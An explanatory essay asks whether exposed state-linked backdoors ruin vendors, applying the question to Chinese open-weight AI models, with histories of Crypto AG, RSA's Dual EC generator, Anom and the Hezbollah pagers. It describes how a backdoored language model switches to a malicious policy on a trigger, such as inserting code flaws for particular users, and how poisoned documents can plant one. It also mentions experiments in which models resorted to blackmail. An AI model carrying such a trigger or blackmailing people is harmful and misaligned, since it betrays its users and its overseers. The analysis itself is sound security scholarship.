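# Do trusted vendors lose their reputation when a state-linked compromise is exposed?

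## What is the "too risky to backdoor" argument?

The "too risky to backdoor" argument is the informal reasoning that no company or government would hide a backdoor in a widely used technology product, because somebody would eventually find it and the discovery would ruin the supplier. A backdoor is a hidden feature, put in on purpose, that gives someone access or control the user did not agree to. The founder of Huawei, the telecoms company, has used this argument to defend it. People now reason the same way about whether to trust AI models that anyone can download. Many of the most popular of these models come from Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

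The argument predicts that exposure reliably destroys vendors, and past cases can test this. From the cipher machines of the 1950s onwards, a fair number of products have turned out to contain weaknesses that a government arranged, and others have faced unproven accusations.

### Open weights and hidden behaviour

A large language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine what output it produces for a given input. Training adjusts these numbers using huge amounts of example data. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) uses "open-weight" for models whose weights are free to download, use and modify. Anyone with suitable hardware can run such a model outside the developer's own app. Many people reserve the term "open-source AI" for releases that also include the training data and training code, which few developers provide.

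This matters because training can give a model behaviour that appears only in special circumstances. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, describes a backdoored system as one that follows two different policies. In simplified notation, with x for everything the system receives and a for what it then does:

- p(a | x) = p_benign(a | x) when T(x) = 0
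- p(a | x) = p_malicious(a | x) when T(x) = 1

T is the trigger, a condition on the input that switches the hidden behaviour on. Whoever plants the backdoor wants the malicious policy to work when T = 1, ordinary performance to stay intact when T = 0, and few accidental activations. The trigger can be a strange password, a date, two or three technical terms occurring together, the user's language or organisation, the name of a connected tool, or something that builds up over several turns of conversation. In a hypothetical case, a coding model might write sound code for almost everyone but leave a subtle security hole whenever the file names suggest that the user works for a particular defence ministry.

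In conventional software, a reviewer with the source code could in principle read the line that checks for the ministry's name. Matsuoka points out that model weights cannot be inspected this way. No mature method translates a suspicious pattern of parameters into a description of behaviour, and there may be no known-clean copy to compare against. Testing the model from outside is also limited, because standard benchmarks consist of common tasks and so exercise its benign behaviour almost exclusively. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes how someone who downloads a model from a public repository usually cannot inspect the training data or check the file against the original weights, and can only enter inputs and observe outputs. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) wrote in *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese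 open models* that, with the training data closed, nobody can conclusively rule out that a model would add backdoors to the code it generates.

Open weights give users some protection. A model running on a machine with no network access cannot send data to its maker, even if it was trained to. Outsiders can also keep an exact copy and study it for as long as they like, which they cannot do with a model that stays on its maker's servers.

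### The argument at full strength

The argument's strongest point is that those copies are permanent. A company that publishes a backdoored model gives the evidence to everyone, including its rivals and several hostile intelligence services, and can never recall it. The backdoor has to evade both today's detection methods and any that researchers invent over the following decade. If a single working trigger became public, anyone could reproduce the hidden behaviour at home. Customers could switch to a competing model fairly cheaply. The company would be risking all of its business for access to users it cannot choose in advance.

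Chinese labs in particular may also have a reputation to lose. In a 2024 interview, Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, said of open source that "contributing to it earns us respect". *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) quotes the remark and lists geopolitical prestige among five explanations for China's open releases. In July 2026 Xi Jinping announced an AI cooperation body of 29 countries. If free models bring the state respect and influence, a proven backdoor would damage the state's standing as well as the company's.

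Put this way, the argument rests on four premises:

1. Someone would probably find the backdoor.
2. Investigators would trace it to the maker.
3. Customers would then leave in large numbers.
4. That loss would fall on whoever decides whether to insert the backdoor.

The first three steps form a chain, so the final outcome can be much less likely than any single step. If, for illustration, each step had a 70% chance of happening given the one before, a planted backdoor would have about a 34% chance of ending in a mass departure of customers. That might still deter a company. Whether it would deter a government depends on what the government stands to gain and how much of the loss it would bear.

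### Who has made it

The clearest statement of the argument comes from Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, when the United States was accusing the company of exposing its customers to Chinese espionage. "We would lose all our business," he told the BBC in February 2019, "and then we would not be able to repay the banks." CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster, reprinted the remark in *5G and Huawei's fate* (2019), but the argument is Ren's own. He assumes that a backdoor would be discovered and that people would blame Huawei for it. He says outright that customers would leave and that he would bear the financial loss.

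Ren also promised in January 2019 that "we would rather shut Huawei down" than harm customers for the company's own gain, a remark Huawei (2019) published on its website. CBS News' *Huawei founder says he would defy Chinese law on intelligence gathering* quotes him a month later as saying of a legal order to install a backdoor, "we would firmly reject that." The reputational argument is supposed to persuade even listeners who think Ren is lying, because it appeals to his self-interest, but his promises persuade only those who believe both that he means them and that a Chinese company could refuse.

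Nvidia, the American chip designer, was in a similar position in the summer of 2025. On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned the company over concerns that someone could track its H20 chips and switch them off remotely. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia denied having backdoors. In August its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., published a statement aimed at policymakers in Washington, where some wanted exported chips to carry such controls. Techyes quotes him as writing that "there is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor" and that kill switches are "an open invitation for disaster". His argument is mostly about security, because a hidden way in is a vulnerability no matter who asked for it. He touches on reputation when he warns of irreparable harm to America's economic and security interests, which would hurt the country as well as the firm.

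Nobody seems to have published a careful version of the reputational argument about AI models, though people make it informally when discussing Chinese models. The prominent public defences of these models rest on other grounds. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, dismissed the backdoor worry as a "misconception" in Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026), arguing that companies can customise a downloaded model and confine it to a secure "sandbox", and that outside researchers can inspect it. Samm Sacks, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, argued in July 2026 that what matters is who "owns and operates" the server, Semafor reported. A commentator in KrASIA told users who host a Chinese model themselves that "you have full control over the model".

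These replies answer the fear that a model will send data to Beijing well, but they do much less to address harm caused by the model's output. If a sandboxed model writes code with a concealed flaw and an engineer ships that code, the flaw leaves the sandbox too. Inspecting the weights is difficult for the reasons already described. So anyone who wants to dismiss the possibility of sabotaged output still needs something like the reputational argument.

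Sceptics have not refuted it either. Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks*, focuses on how hard backdoors are to find and on the legal duties of Chinese companies. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, accepts that Chinese models could carry backdoors but still opposes a blanket ban. As of August 2026, nobody had publicly documented a backdoor in a major Chinese model, according to Rest of World reporting summarised in Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented* (2026). One would expect this if fear of exposure deters makers from planting backdoors, but also if backdoors exist undetected or if no one has yet wanted to plant one, which is why older products are worth examining.

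### Four kinds of vendor

The older cases differ in how much the vendor knew and in who made the decision, and this changes what each can show.

| Vendor | Example | What its history can test |
|---|---|---|
| Owned: a state secretly controls the company | Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines that the CIA and West German intelligence bought in 1970 | Whether a state will risk a company it owns |
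| Complicit: the company knowingly helps | RSA Security, an American firm that reportedly took $10 million to favour a number generator the National Security Agency had weakened; it denies knowing of the flaw | Whether fear of ruin restrains a company with a choice |
| Unwitting: a state alters the product without the company's knowledge | SolarWinds, an American software firm whose updates Russian intelligence altered | How customers treat a vendor that is itself a victim |
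| Accused: suspicion without public proof | Huawei | What suspicion alone costs |

The argument is about complicit vendors, since it depends on a company weighing a request and deciding that the risk is too great. Complicity is the hardest thing to establish because an exposed company has every reason to present itself as unwitting. RSA's denial shows how long such a dispute can stay open.

The other kinds of case are weaker evidence. Customers who forgive an unwitting vendor may do so because it was innocent, and they might treat a guilty one more harshly. With an owned vendor, the state may simply accept commercial ruin as part of an intelligence operation. Accused vendors are also a problem because governments often act before customers do. As Lawfare notes, there is no publicly confirmed case of a state using a Huawei backdoor for espionage, so Huawei's losses can't show how much a vendor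 would lose if its guilt were proven. Accusations can also be partly for show. After the Nvidia summons, media around the world took a commentary titled "How Can I Trust You, Nvidia?" for a rebuke by the Communist Party's main newspaper. In *_China_Chatbot_26*, Colville cites a colleague who read the piece more closely and found it much less serious, intended to kick up a fuss.

A model maker could fall under any of the four headings. It could even train a backdoored model unwittingly. Fedasiuk cites research by Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a model with 13 billion parameters.

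### What would count as evidence

To judge how likely someone is to find a backdoor, we can measure the time hidden, which is the number of years from the compromise to the first credible public evidence of it. Short times would support the argument, especially where outsiders found the flaw by examining the product. Compromises that stayed hidden for decades, or came out only because an insider talked, would count against it. Even a careful record contains only the compromises that somebody found, so it will make discovery look more likely than it is.

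Attribution means showing who put a backdoor in and that it was deliberate. Admissions and internal documents would support this premise, and unresolved disputes over whether a flaw was an honest mistake would count against it. Attribution looks difficult for AI models. According to Matsuoka, a backdoor could come from the original developer, people who fine-tune a model, merge it with others or compress it, a compromised download service, or outsiders who contaminate the training data. A model may also behave harmfully under certain conditions even if nobody planted a backdoor. In experiments by Anthropic, models from several developers sometimes resorted to blackmail when the scenario left no other apparent route to their goal. A developer whose model behaves harmfully could therefore deny planting a backdoor on several grounds, some of which may be true.

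To support the premise that customers leave after exposure, a study would have to show that sales fell among buyers who were free to stay. Fines, repair costs and government bans are real losses, but not reputational ones. Evidence against the premise would include a vendor that kept growing or recovered within a year or two, or customers who distrusted the product but kept it because replacing it was too expensive.

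A loss of trust is harder to measure when models are free, because users who run downloaded copies pay the maker nothing and no central register records who runs what. It would show up instead in the maker's paid businesses. Kotasthane and colleagues point to Alibaba, whose cloud revenue rose 34% year on year in the September 2025 quarter, partly because developers building on its free Qwen models rent its computers. Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot AI, has said that open release helps the company find downstream customers. Some of the loss may already have happened. Willison quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert as saying that people vastly underestimate how many companies cannot use Qwen or DeepSeek models because they are Chinese. A vendor has less to fear from exposure if the most suspicious companies never bought from it.

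The argument also depends on who decides whether to install a backdoor. Ren insisted that no Chinese law requires companies to install them. Fedasiuk cites the 2017 National Intelligence Law, under which companies "must support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work". Both statements can be true, because a general duty to cooperate can cover backdoors without mentioning them. Cases where a company refused such a request without being punished, or where a government dropped a plan in order to protect the vendor, would support the argument. Cases where a government went ahead and let the vendor suffer the consequences would be strong evidence against it. So would any compromise the vendor's managers never knew about, since their fear of ruin could not have prevented it.

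## What happened to vendors that intelligence services secretly owned?

The best-documented vendor of this kind is the Swiss firm Crypto AG, whose machines governments used to encrypt messages to their embassies and armies. It cooperated with American intelligence from the early 1950s, and the CIA owned at least half of it from 1970 to 2018. Most of the evidence comes from two secret internal histories, one by the CIA and one by West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND. The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF obtained them and published the story together with Swiss television in February 2020. Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, by two cipher-machine specialists who advised the journalists, retells the histories in detail.

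### From a handshake to a purchase

Boris Hagelin, the company's Swedish founder, grew rich by selling the US Army the rights to a portable cipher machine during the Second World War. After the war most countries used Hagelin machines, and American codebreakers could read the messages sent on them. By 1950 he was working on a stronger model, the CX-52, whose irregularly turning wheels defeated every existing method of attack. His friend William Friedman, one of America's leading cryptologists, wanted a deal before the CX-52 went on sale.

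Friedman proposed that Hagelin sell only breakable machines, let the CIA decide who could have the CX-52, and receive $700,000 in return. Officials in Washington rejected this twice because they did not trust Hagelin, but he acted as though they had agreed, telling the Americans who his customers were and sending Friedman a nearly finished CX-52. The National Security Archive (2020), a research centre that campaigns for declassification, traces this "gentlemen's understanding" to a 1951 meeting at the Cosmos Club in Washington. The National Security Agency (NSA), the American codebreaking service founded the following year, reviewed the arrangement several times but never put it in writing.

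Hagelin lost money by turning customers away, and he did not always do so. In 1957, with unsold stock piling up, he secretly sold 347 CX machines to countries on the forbidden list. Under a written agreement of November 1960, the CIA gave him $600,000 for lost sales and $75,000 a year as a consultant, and it added more in 1963 when the NSA tightened the rules. His losses came from refusing orders, before anyone had exposed him, but the payments are an early sign that a government can cover a vendor's commercial losses if it wants the intelligence badly enough.

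In 1967 the French and West German services offered to buy Hagelin's company. Hagelin told the CIA, and after long hesitation the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, bought it together in June 1970 and shut the French out. Crypto Museum puts the price at 25 million Swiss francs, or about $7 million, while Kornbluh (2020), in *The CIA rigged foreign spy devices for years*, gives $5.75 million. The new owners hid behind bearer shares, a Liechtenstein law firm and a German trustee company, and neither firm knew that the CIA was involved. Siemens, the German engineering company, agreed to pose as the owner if anyone asked, which gave the agencies a cover story in case of partial exposure. The Washington Post reporter Greg Miller explained in NPR's *Uncovering The CIA's Audacious Operation That Gave Them Access To State Secrets* that usually only the chief executive and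 one or two board members knew the truth.

### How the weakening worked

A cipher machine of this type turns a secret key into a long stream of characters that looks random, and adds the stream to the message. The recipient's machine produces the same stream from the same key and subtracts it. An eavesdropper who can predict the stream can read the messages.

The first methods did not change the machines. Hagelin kept the strong models away from certain countries, and in the 1960s the NSA and CIA agreed to rewrite the instruction manuals to give different customers different advice on secure use. In 1965 Peter Jenks of the NSA found a better method, which changed the CX-52 itself. On some settings the machine's key stream repeated after a short cycle, which made it easy to break. Jenks lengthened the cycle but made the wheels move in a way he could predict. Hagelin knew this, and his company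 advertised the result as the more secure CX-52M. Customers ordered it in quantity.

Electronic machines made the trick easier to hide. They generated their streams with shift registers, which are rows of n bits. At every step the register puts out one bit, moves the others along by one place, and fills the gap with a sum of bits from chosen positions:

s(t+n) = c₁·s(t+n−1) + c₂·s(t+n−2) + … + cₙ·s(t)  (mod 2)

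Each c is 0 or 1 and marks whether the designer has connected that position. A 16-bit register can run for up to 2¹⁶ − 1 = 65,535 steps before it repeats, and its output passes simple tests of randomness. But it is weak on its own because every new bit is just a sum of old ones. Someone who can guess 2n consecutive bits of the stream, for example from a standard greeting at the top of a message, can solve for the connections and predict everything that follows. Designers therefore combine several registers in more complicated ways, and whoever chooses the combination can hide a mathematical shortcut in the resulting circuit.

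From the mid-1960s the NSA supplied cipher designs to Crypto AG, either directly or through the American electronics company Motorola and a CIA cover firm, Intercom Associates. West Germany's cipher authority supplied others. The HC-500 series of the late 1970s contained an NSA algorithm that its designer expected to last at least 20 years. Within two years of the launch, Jürg Spörndli, a Crypto AG engineer who knew nothing of the plot, discovered that 100 characters of known text were enough to break it. Crypto Museum knows of only one product with a cruder backdoor, a voice encryptor that hid the key in the opening signal of each transmission. In the rest, the backdoor was a weaker algorithm, which would have looked like mediocre engineering to an outsider who found it.

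More than 120 countries bought from Crypto AG, according to Miller. In 1977 the NSA was reading about 57% of the encrypted messages it intercepted. Without the company, by the CIA history's estimate, it would have read 29% or less. By the end of the 1970s the NSA could read 96% of traffic from Crypto AG's rigged electronic machines, but only about 7% from the new machines made by Gretag, an independent Swiss rival. The agencies monitored Egypt's messages home from the Camp David peace talks of 1978 and Iran's deliberations during the hostage crisis that began in 1979. The Soviet Union and China, Washington's main adversaries, never bought the machines, because they did not trust a Western supplier and could build their own.

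### Customers who noticed

Several governments found weaknesses on their own long before the press took an interest. Crypto Museum describes these episodes, which show how buyers acted once they had technical evidence.

| When | Customer | What it complained of | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | Italy and Egypt | A weak algorithm in the H-460, the first electronic model | The company fitted a better one, which the NSA could still read |
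| 1978 | Egypt | A similar flaw in a teleprinter encryptor | Egypt received an NSA repair that was still breakable |
| 1979 | Argentina's navy | The HC-500 flaw that Spörndli had found | It accepted an NSA repair and wanted help attacking its neighbours' machines |
| Early 1980s | Chile | Weak algorithms in general | It threatened to buy from the American firm Datotek, then stayed for an "exclusive" algorithm |
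| After the 1982 Falklands War | Argentina | Britain and the US had read its messages | It accepted that only its old voice scramblers had failed, and went on buying |
| 1980s | Egypt | Continuing suspicion | It bought from Mils Electronic, an Austrian firm that Western intelligence also controlled |

Kjell-Ove Widman, a Swedish mathematics professor who joined the company around 1980 with the agencies' full knowledge, was responsible for much of this. He admitted to customers that the old algorithms were weak, said they predated him, and offered new ones that resisted the attacks the customers knew about. His candour reassured them. *Operation Rubicon*, by Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring, describes the same pattern, in which suspicious clients received upgraded machines that were no more secure but usually settled their worries.

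The company's own engineers were harder to manage, because they kept repairing the flaws. Peter Frutiger, the head of research, replaced Syria's rigged algorithm with a secure one. The NSA could no longer read the communications of a country it cared about, and the chief executive dismissed Frutiger in 1977. Mengia Caflisch, hired the next year despite warnings from Washington that she was too bright, soon broke the HC-500's repaired algorithm. She then designed an unbreakable machine, and the company made 50 before the NSA could intervene. The agencies allowed those to be sold because the buyers were banks. Several of these employees later became sources for the press.

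### The public warnings

The first leaks came from Friedman's papers, which went to a library in Virginia after his death in 1969. A 1977 biography touched on his dealings with Hagelin, and in 1982 James Bamford's book *The Puzzle Palace* drew on letters between the two men. The NSA removed the sensitive papers from the library, and the CIA searched Hagelin's study, with his consent, and removed anything that linked him to American intelligence. Any effect of the books on Crypto AG's accounts was small, as the company did not have a year without a profit until 1987.

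A much more public warning came in April 1986, after a bomb killed people at the La Belle discotheque in West Berlin. President Ronald Reagan went on television and described messages between Libya and its embassy in East Berlin. Other governments using the same Crypto AG equipment could infer that the United States was able to read their messages too. Iranian officials questioned Hans Bühler, the Crypto AG salesman who handled their account, but kept using the machines. In 1988 American codebreakers read 19,000 Iranian messages, 80 to 90% of the country's total. Libya was still among the Crypto AG users on the NSA's target list in the late 1980s.

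Iran had been one of the company's most loyal customers, through a revolution and years of rumours, and by 1990 it was the target that yielded the best intelligence. In March 1992 it arrested Bühler in Tehran and held him for nine months. Crypto Museum's *Hans Bühler* says that the charges were spying, bribery, illegal contacts and illegal use of alcohol, and that Iran never mentioned rigged equipment. The CIA later concluded that the Iranians had probably seized him as a bargaining chip for a countryman whom the Swiss had arrested over a murder in France. Miller, who has read the CIA history, writes, however, that the interrogators said they thought something was wrong with the devices and demanded the truth, which Bühler did not know. Dobson and colleagues also write that Iran had begun to suspect the machines. If Miller is right, Iran had suspicions but no proof, and nine months of daily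 interrogation gave it none. Iran's orders after the arrest would be the best guide to what it concluded, but neither Crypto Museum nor Miller traces them.

The BND secretly paid Bühler's $1 million bail. Crypto AG dismissed him in March 1993, against the wishes of its owners, who thought it safer to keep him on. He contacted Frutiger and went to the police and the press. In March 1994 he appeared on Swiss and Austrian television, and a Swiss journalist, Res Strehle, published a book on the case. Bühler correctly named the BND as the owner. The company's chief executive, Michael Grupe, dismissed the claims on air as old allegations by disgruntled employees. He said the German and Swiss governments were customers and would never buy equipment they had rigged themselves.

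That reply was clever because Germany and Switzerland did buy from Crypto AG, but they were among the few countries allowed the secure versions. A vendor that weakens only some of its products can still point to satisfied customers, who will find nothing wrong however closely they inspect their own machines.

Swiss officials also helped. The federal police had quietly examined some machines after Frutiger first complained in 1977. They found algorithms that were "not what they should be", but too little evidence to go to court. When Bühler also complained, a Swiss military intelligence official told the CIA he could make sure that no investigation would officially find manipulation. The police closed the case in December 1994. The following year Bühler, facing a lawsuit, signed a settlement in which he withdrew the accusation and agreed to pay 100,000 francs every time he spoke to the press.

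On 10 December 1995 the Baltimore Sun published the first documentary evidence, the minutes of an August 1975 meeting at Motorola. They listed an NSA cryptographer, Nora Mackebee, among those advising Crypto AG on its designs. The German magazine Der Spiegel ran a similar story in 1996, based on a former employee's account of Mackebee's visits. Grupe called the Sun's allegations "pure invention". A third article, by Wayne Madsen in 1998, was mostly right but suggested that the machines sent the key with each message, which was false for nearly all of them. Strehle's book had also weakened its case, with an unproven theory that Hagelin's son was murdered.

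The Bühler affair may well have cost Crypto AG business, but the company's decline began too early for the scandal to be its main cause. Crypto Museum calls the affair the most damaging episode in the operation's history, yet it names no government that stopped buying from the company because of it. Crypto AG was struggling to survive by 1995, but its profits had been falling since the late 1980s, when a recession began and more governments started to build their own equipment. Iraq had already done so because Saddam Hussein insisted on domestic machines.

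The NSA itself also disclosed material in 2015, when, Kornbluh notes, it posted some 7,600 documents about Friedman's career, including censored versions of his correspondence with Hagelin. Crypto AG traded for nearly three more years. When the full story appeared in 2020, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA* (2020) that it "isn't really news". The new part was the formerly secret paperwork describing the details. Credible documentary evidence had reached the public 25 years after the purchase, and confirmation took 50.

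### Why the secret survived

Denials clearly helped, but they only worked on customers who could not check them. The countries most exposed to the operation were mostly the ones least able to prove it. Argentina's navy found a real flaw in 1979 and received a real repair, but it would have needed cryptanalysts as good as the NSA's to know that the repair was also rigged. Egypt's experts complained for years, but when Widman questioned them in the 1980s, he found that they were criticising features unrelated to security and realised that they were guessing.

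Even good evidence that a product was weak did not show that anyone had weakened it on purpose, because each flaw could be explained innocently. The company promptly said that the design was old, the engineer had left, or the voice scramblers were analogue. The minutes that surfaced in 1995 were different because they named an NSA employee, but they recorded a single meeting two decades earlier.

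Customers who no longer believed the explanations had to decide where else to buy. In the 1970s Crypto AG supplied 80 to 90% of the world market. The leaked documents list Siemens, Philips, Telefunken, Rohde & Schwarz, Datotek and several other firms as controlled by Western intelligence, and only Gretag and an Australian company, RanData, as outside its control. The agencies tried to keep customers away from Gretag. A former BND officer recalled price concessions and smear campaigns against its machines, and Miller reports that Crypto AG's salesmen carried boxes of Rolex watches to Saudi officials. When Chile threatened to switch to Datotek, Widman told its officials that Datotek would not get an export licence, which he could be sure of because the NSA would have refused it.

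Switching was also difficult because two cipher machines can communicate only if they use the same algorithm. A foreign ministry that wants to change supplier therefore has to replace the machines in all of its embassies and retrain the clerks. Crypto AG could offer to solve the immediate problem in its HC-520 model with three new chips. But these difficulties can't have been decisive for every customer, because Egypt did move some of its business. It still ended up with a supplier that Western intelligence controlled.

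The lack of proof seems the most important of these explanations, followed closely by the lack of uncompromised suppliers, which is peculiar to this market. The intelligence services could close off the alternatives because only a handful of firms made diplomatic cipher machines, nearly all of them in allied or neutral countries. In a market with many independent suppliers, a suspicious customer would have had a better chance of finding a secure machine.

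### The owners part ways

The Bühler affair presented Germany and the United States with the same risk at the same time, and they responded differently. Germany had just reunified and was building closer ties with European countries, some of which the operation was spying on. According to Miller, German officials feared they would bear the brunt of any political or economic fallout. They were also unwilling to put new money into a company that no longer covered its costs. The BND signed its exit in December 1993 and gave up its shares in June 1994. The CIA bought out the BND's stake and continued the operation for 24 years, even as the company lost money.

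So fear of exposure did stop one state, but only after two decades of success, when the Cold War was over and the profits had gone. The CIA gave the BND $17.1 million when it left, more than the roughly $3.5 million the BND had paid for its half in 1970 (some $13 million in 1994 prices). Miller says BND officials regretted the decision and thought politicians had forced it on them.

Crypto AG went out of business mostly because technology changed. Strong encryption standards became public, cryptography moved from special machines into ordinary software, and phones and fibre-optic cables made messages harder to intercept. The company sold its buildings in 2017. In January 2018 a Swedish entrepreneur, Andreas Linde, took over its international products and service contracts and founded Crypto International AG. He may have known nothing of the CIA's role. Three members of the old board led buyouts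 of the Swiss government business, now called CyOne, and of a security subsidiary, InfoGuard. The original company went into liquidation in October 2019, four months before the CIA's role was exposed, so exposure did not destroy it as the too-risky argument would imply.

The Swiss government penalised Linde's firm instead, suspending its export licence as soon as the story broke in February 2020. Police raided its offices in March, and in July the firm announced the dismissal of 83 of its 85 staff. This collapse does not show that customers stopped trusting the firm, because a company that sells to foreign governments cannot survive without an export licence. At least one customer, Sweden, wanted to keep buying. Its authorities were angry that they could no longer get the equipment, and it reportedly called off celebrations of a century of diplomatic relations with Switzerland partly for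 that reason. Sweden was a special case, since its intelligence service had known the secret and its purchases had always been secure. CyOne sold to the Swiss market, so it had much less to lose from an export ban.

A Swiss parliamentary inquiry reported in November 2020 that the country's intelligence service had known about the operation since at least 1993 and had used the intelligence it produced. The head of the service lost his post the following year. The United States and Germany faced few consequences. A former minister in the German chancellery confirmed the operation to ZDF and defended it, saying it had made the world a little safer.

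### The other rigged suppliers

The parliamentary inquiry also found that a second Swiss firm had sold rigged equipment under CIA control, and Swiss television identified it as Omnisec. In 1991 the American telecoms company AT&T took over Gretag, the one serious independent competitor. The CIA had pushed for the sale to gain access to the encryptors that protected payment messages between banks. But Gretag had just sold that part of its business to Omnisec without knowing who owned it, and so had accidentally handed its banking customers to the CIA.

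Philips, the Dutch electronics company, was complicit but not secretly owned by an intelligence service. In 1982 it introduced Aroflex, a secure machine it had developed with Siemens for NATO. Türkiye wanted extra units for its diplomats, but the NSA was determined to keep it from getting them. Siemens offered Türkiye a civilian version whose messages Dutch naval intelligence could read. Türkiye refused it, probably because it suspected this. Philips then worked with the NSA and the Dutch security service to build a special model for Türkiye that looked like a genuine Aroflex but was a modified version of the civilian machine.

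The Dutch belonged to Maximator, a secret alliance with Denmark, France, Sweden and West Germany whose existence the computer scientist Bart Jacobs revealed in 2020. Its members shared the knowledge needed to break Crypto AG's ciphers. In 1982 the Dutch navy told Britain what it knew about Argentina's machines. According to Crypto Museum, it did so because the NSA had refused to help, but Miller and Kornbluh both credit the Americans with assisting Britain. At least half a dozen governments could exploit the weakness for decades without the secret becoming public, and none of them warned the victims.

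### Vendors built to be given up

The CIA wanted Crypto AG to last, so it defended the company's reputation for half a century. Other intelligence services have set up suppliers whose reputations they planned to sacrifice.

Anom was a brand of encrypted phone for criminals. In 2018 the FBI recruited a developer who was building the device, and he arranged for the police to receive a copy of every message. Users trusted the phones because other criminals recommended them. By June 2021, more than 300 criminal groups had about 12,000 of them. That month the FBI and its partners in Australia and Europe announced the operation themselves, along with more than 800 arrests. Prosecutors said they hoped the publicity would shatter criminals' confidence in encrypted phones in general. Fear of losing customers could not have restrained this vendor, because its owner, the FBI, had no use for them once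 the arrests had begun.

Israeli intelligence used front companies to sell pagers containing hidden explosives to the militant group Hezbollah. The pagers exploded across Lebanon on 17 September 2024, killing at least a dozen people, injuring thousands and immediately making the compromise public. Crypto Museum (2024) called it an unparalleled covert operation. A front company that exists for one delivery has no later sales to protect, and any obscure new supplier could be such a company, including one that publishes AI models.

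The pagers carried the brand of a real business, the Taiwanese manufacturer Gold Apollo, which had licensed its name. Its founder, Hsu Ching-kuang, told reporters that BAC Consulting, a Budapest company, was responsible for the model. Taiwanese investigators searched Gold Apollo's premises and questioned him. Prosecutors found no evidence that the company took part and closed the case in November 2024 without charging anybody. It is unclear how much business Gold Apollo lost.

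## What happened to vendors that shipped weakened encryption?

RSA Security, unlike Crypto AG, had no secret owner. It was an ordinary American company that could have refused the National Security Agency (NSA), and in the 1990s it had been one of the agency's best-known opponents. RSA shipped a random-number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual EC). The NSA supplied the design, and the US government's standards body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), approved it in 2006. Juniper Networks, which makes network equipment, built the same generator into its products, and intruders later turned its weakness to their own use.

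### How the generator gives itself away

Encryption needs secret random numbers, because an eavesdropper who can guess a key can read whatever it encrypts. A computer collects a little physical randomness and uses an algorithm called a pseudorandom number generator to produce many more random-looking numbers from it. The generator keeps a secret number called its state. Each time a program needs random bits, the generator updates the state and computes an output from it. Programs use some outputs as secret keys and send others unencrypted over the network as "nonces", numbers used only once. Eavesdroppers can see these nonces, so it must be impossible to work out the state from them.

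Dual EC does its arithmetic on an elliptic curve, a set of points (x, y) that satisfy a certain equation, with a rule for adding two points to get a third. Adding a point P to itself s times gives sP. This is quick even when s is 256 bits long, but nobody knows a practical way to get back to s from P and sP. The standard fixes two public points, P and Q. If s₁ is the current state and x( ) means "take the x-coordinate", then:

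- output: r₁ = x(s₁Q)
- next state: s₂ = x(s₁P)

The generator drops the top 16 bits of r₁ and releases the other 240, which is 30 bytes.

Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, set out what happens if someone knows a number d for which P = dQ:

1. The attacker sees one output and tries all 2¹⁶ = 65,536 values for the missing bits. One of them gives the true r₁.
2. An x-coordinate fixes a point on the curve except for the sign of y, and the sign makes no difference here. So the attacker now has the point R = s₁Q, without knowing s₁.
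3. The attacker multiplies by d: dR = d·s₁Q = s₁·dQ = s₁P.
4. The x-coordinate of s₁P is s₂, the generator's next state.

From then on, the attacker can run the generator forwards and compute every later output, including the keys. Whoever picks the points can easily know d by choosing it first and calculating a Q to match. Anyone else would have to find d by solving the problem that all elliptic-curve cryptography relies on. The NSA calls this kind of weakness NOBUS, short for "nobody but us".

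No one has published the d for the official points, so Bernstein and colleagues, with several other researchers, tested the attack by replacing the points in real software with a pair whose d they knew. They then eavesdropped on the encrypted connections that web browsers use. On a small research cluster, recovering the state from the C version of BSAFE, RSA's toolkit for programmers, took them at most two or three seconds. The Java version exposed fewer bits of each output, which left 2³² possibilities to try instead of 2¹⁶, so recovery took up to 64 minutes.

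### Known in 2007, confirmed in 2013

Several people involved in writing the standards knew or suspected that something was wrong. In October 2004 John Kelsey of NIST asked Don Johnson, a colleague on the project, where Q came from. Johnson replied that Q was in essence the public key for some random private key, which meant that somebody might hold that private key, d. He added that there was a safer way to generate Q, but that "NSA kyboshed this idea" and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. Kelsey wrote ten years later that he had not understood why this mattered. Two researchers at the Canadian firm Certicom had worked out the attack by January 2005. They apparently did not tell the committee drafting the American standard, although Certicom sought patents on exploiting the weakness and on avoiding it.

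Niels Ferguson of Microsoft raised the problem with the committee in 2005. The NSA replied that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and that other users could reasonably generate their own. NIST added an appendix explaining how to do so, but recommended against it and refused to certify any product that used its own points. It published the standard in June 2006, over objections from Norwegian and Dutch cryptographers that the outputs were measurably biased. In March 2007 it added a step to the algorithm, officially to protect past outputs if someone stole the generator's internal state. The step also repaired the backdoor, which had often failed when a program mixed in extra data. According to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*, the cryptographer Tanja Lange noticed the change only in January 2014.

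In August 2007 Ferguson and his colleague Dan Shumow presented the attack at a large cryptography conference. They described only the "possibility" of a backdoor, since they could not know whether anyone had kept the secret numbers. Bruce Schneier told Wired readers not to use the generator under any circumstances. NIST replied to him that it had no evidence that anyone had, or would ever have, the secret numbers, and it kept the algorithm in the standard.

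RSA adopted Dual EC in 2004, and outsiders published credible evidence of its weakness only about three years later, just by studying the design. This is what we would expect if the too-risky argument were right. But the evidence had little effect. By the end of 2007, academic cryptographers had dismissed Dual EC and stopped paying attention to it, while dozens of commercial software libraries still offered it and BSAFE still used it by default.

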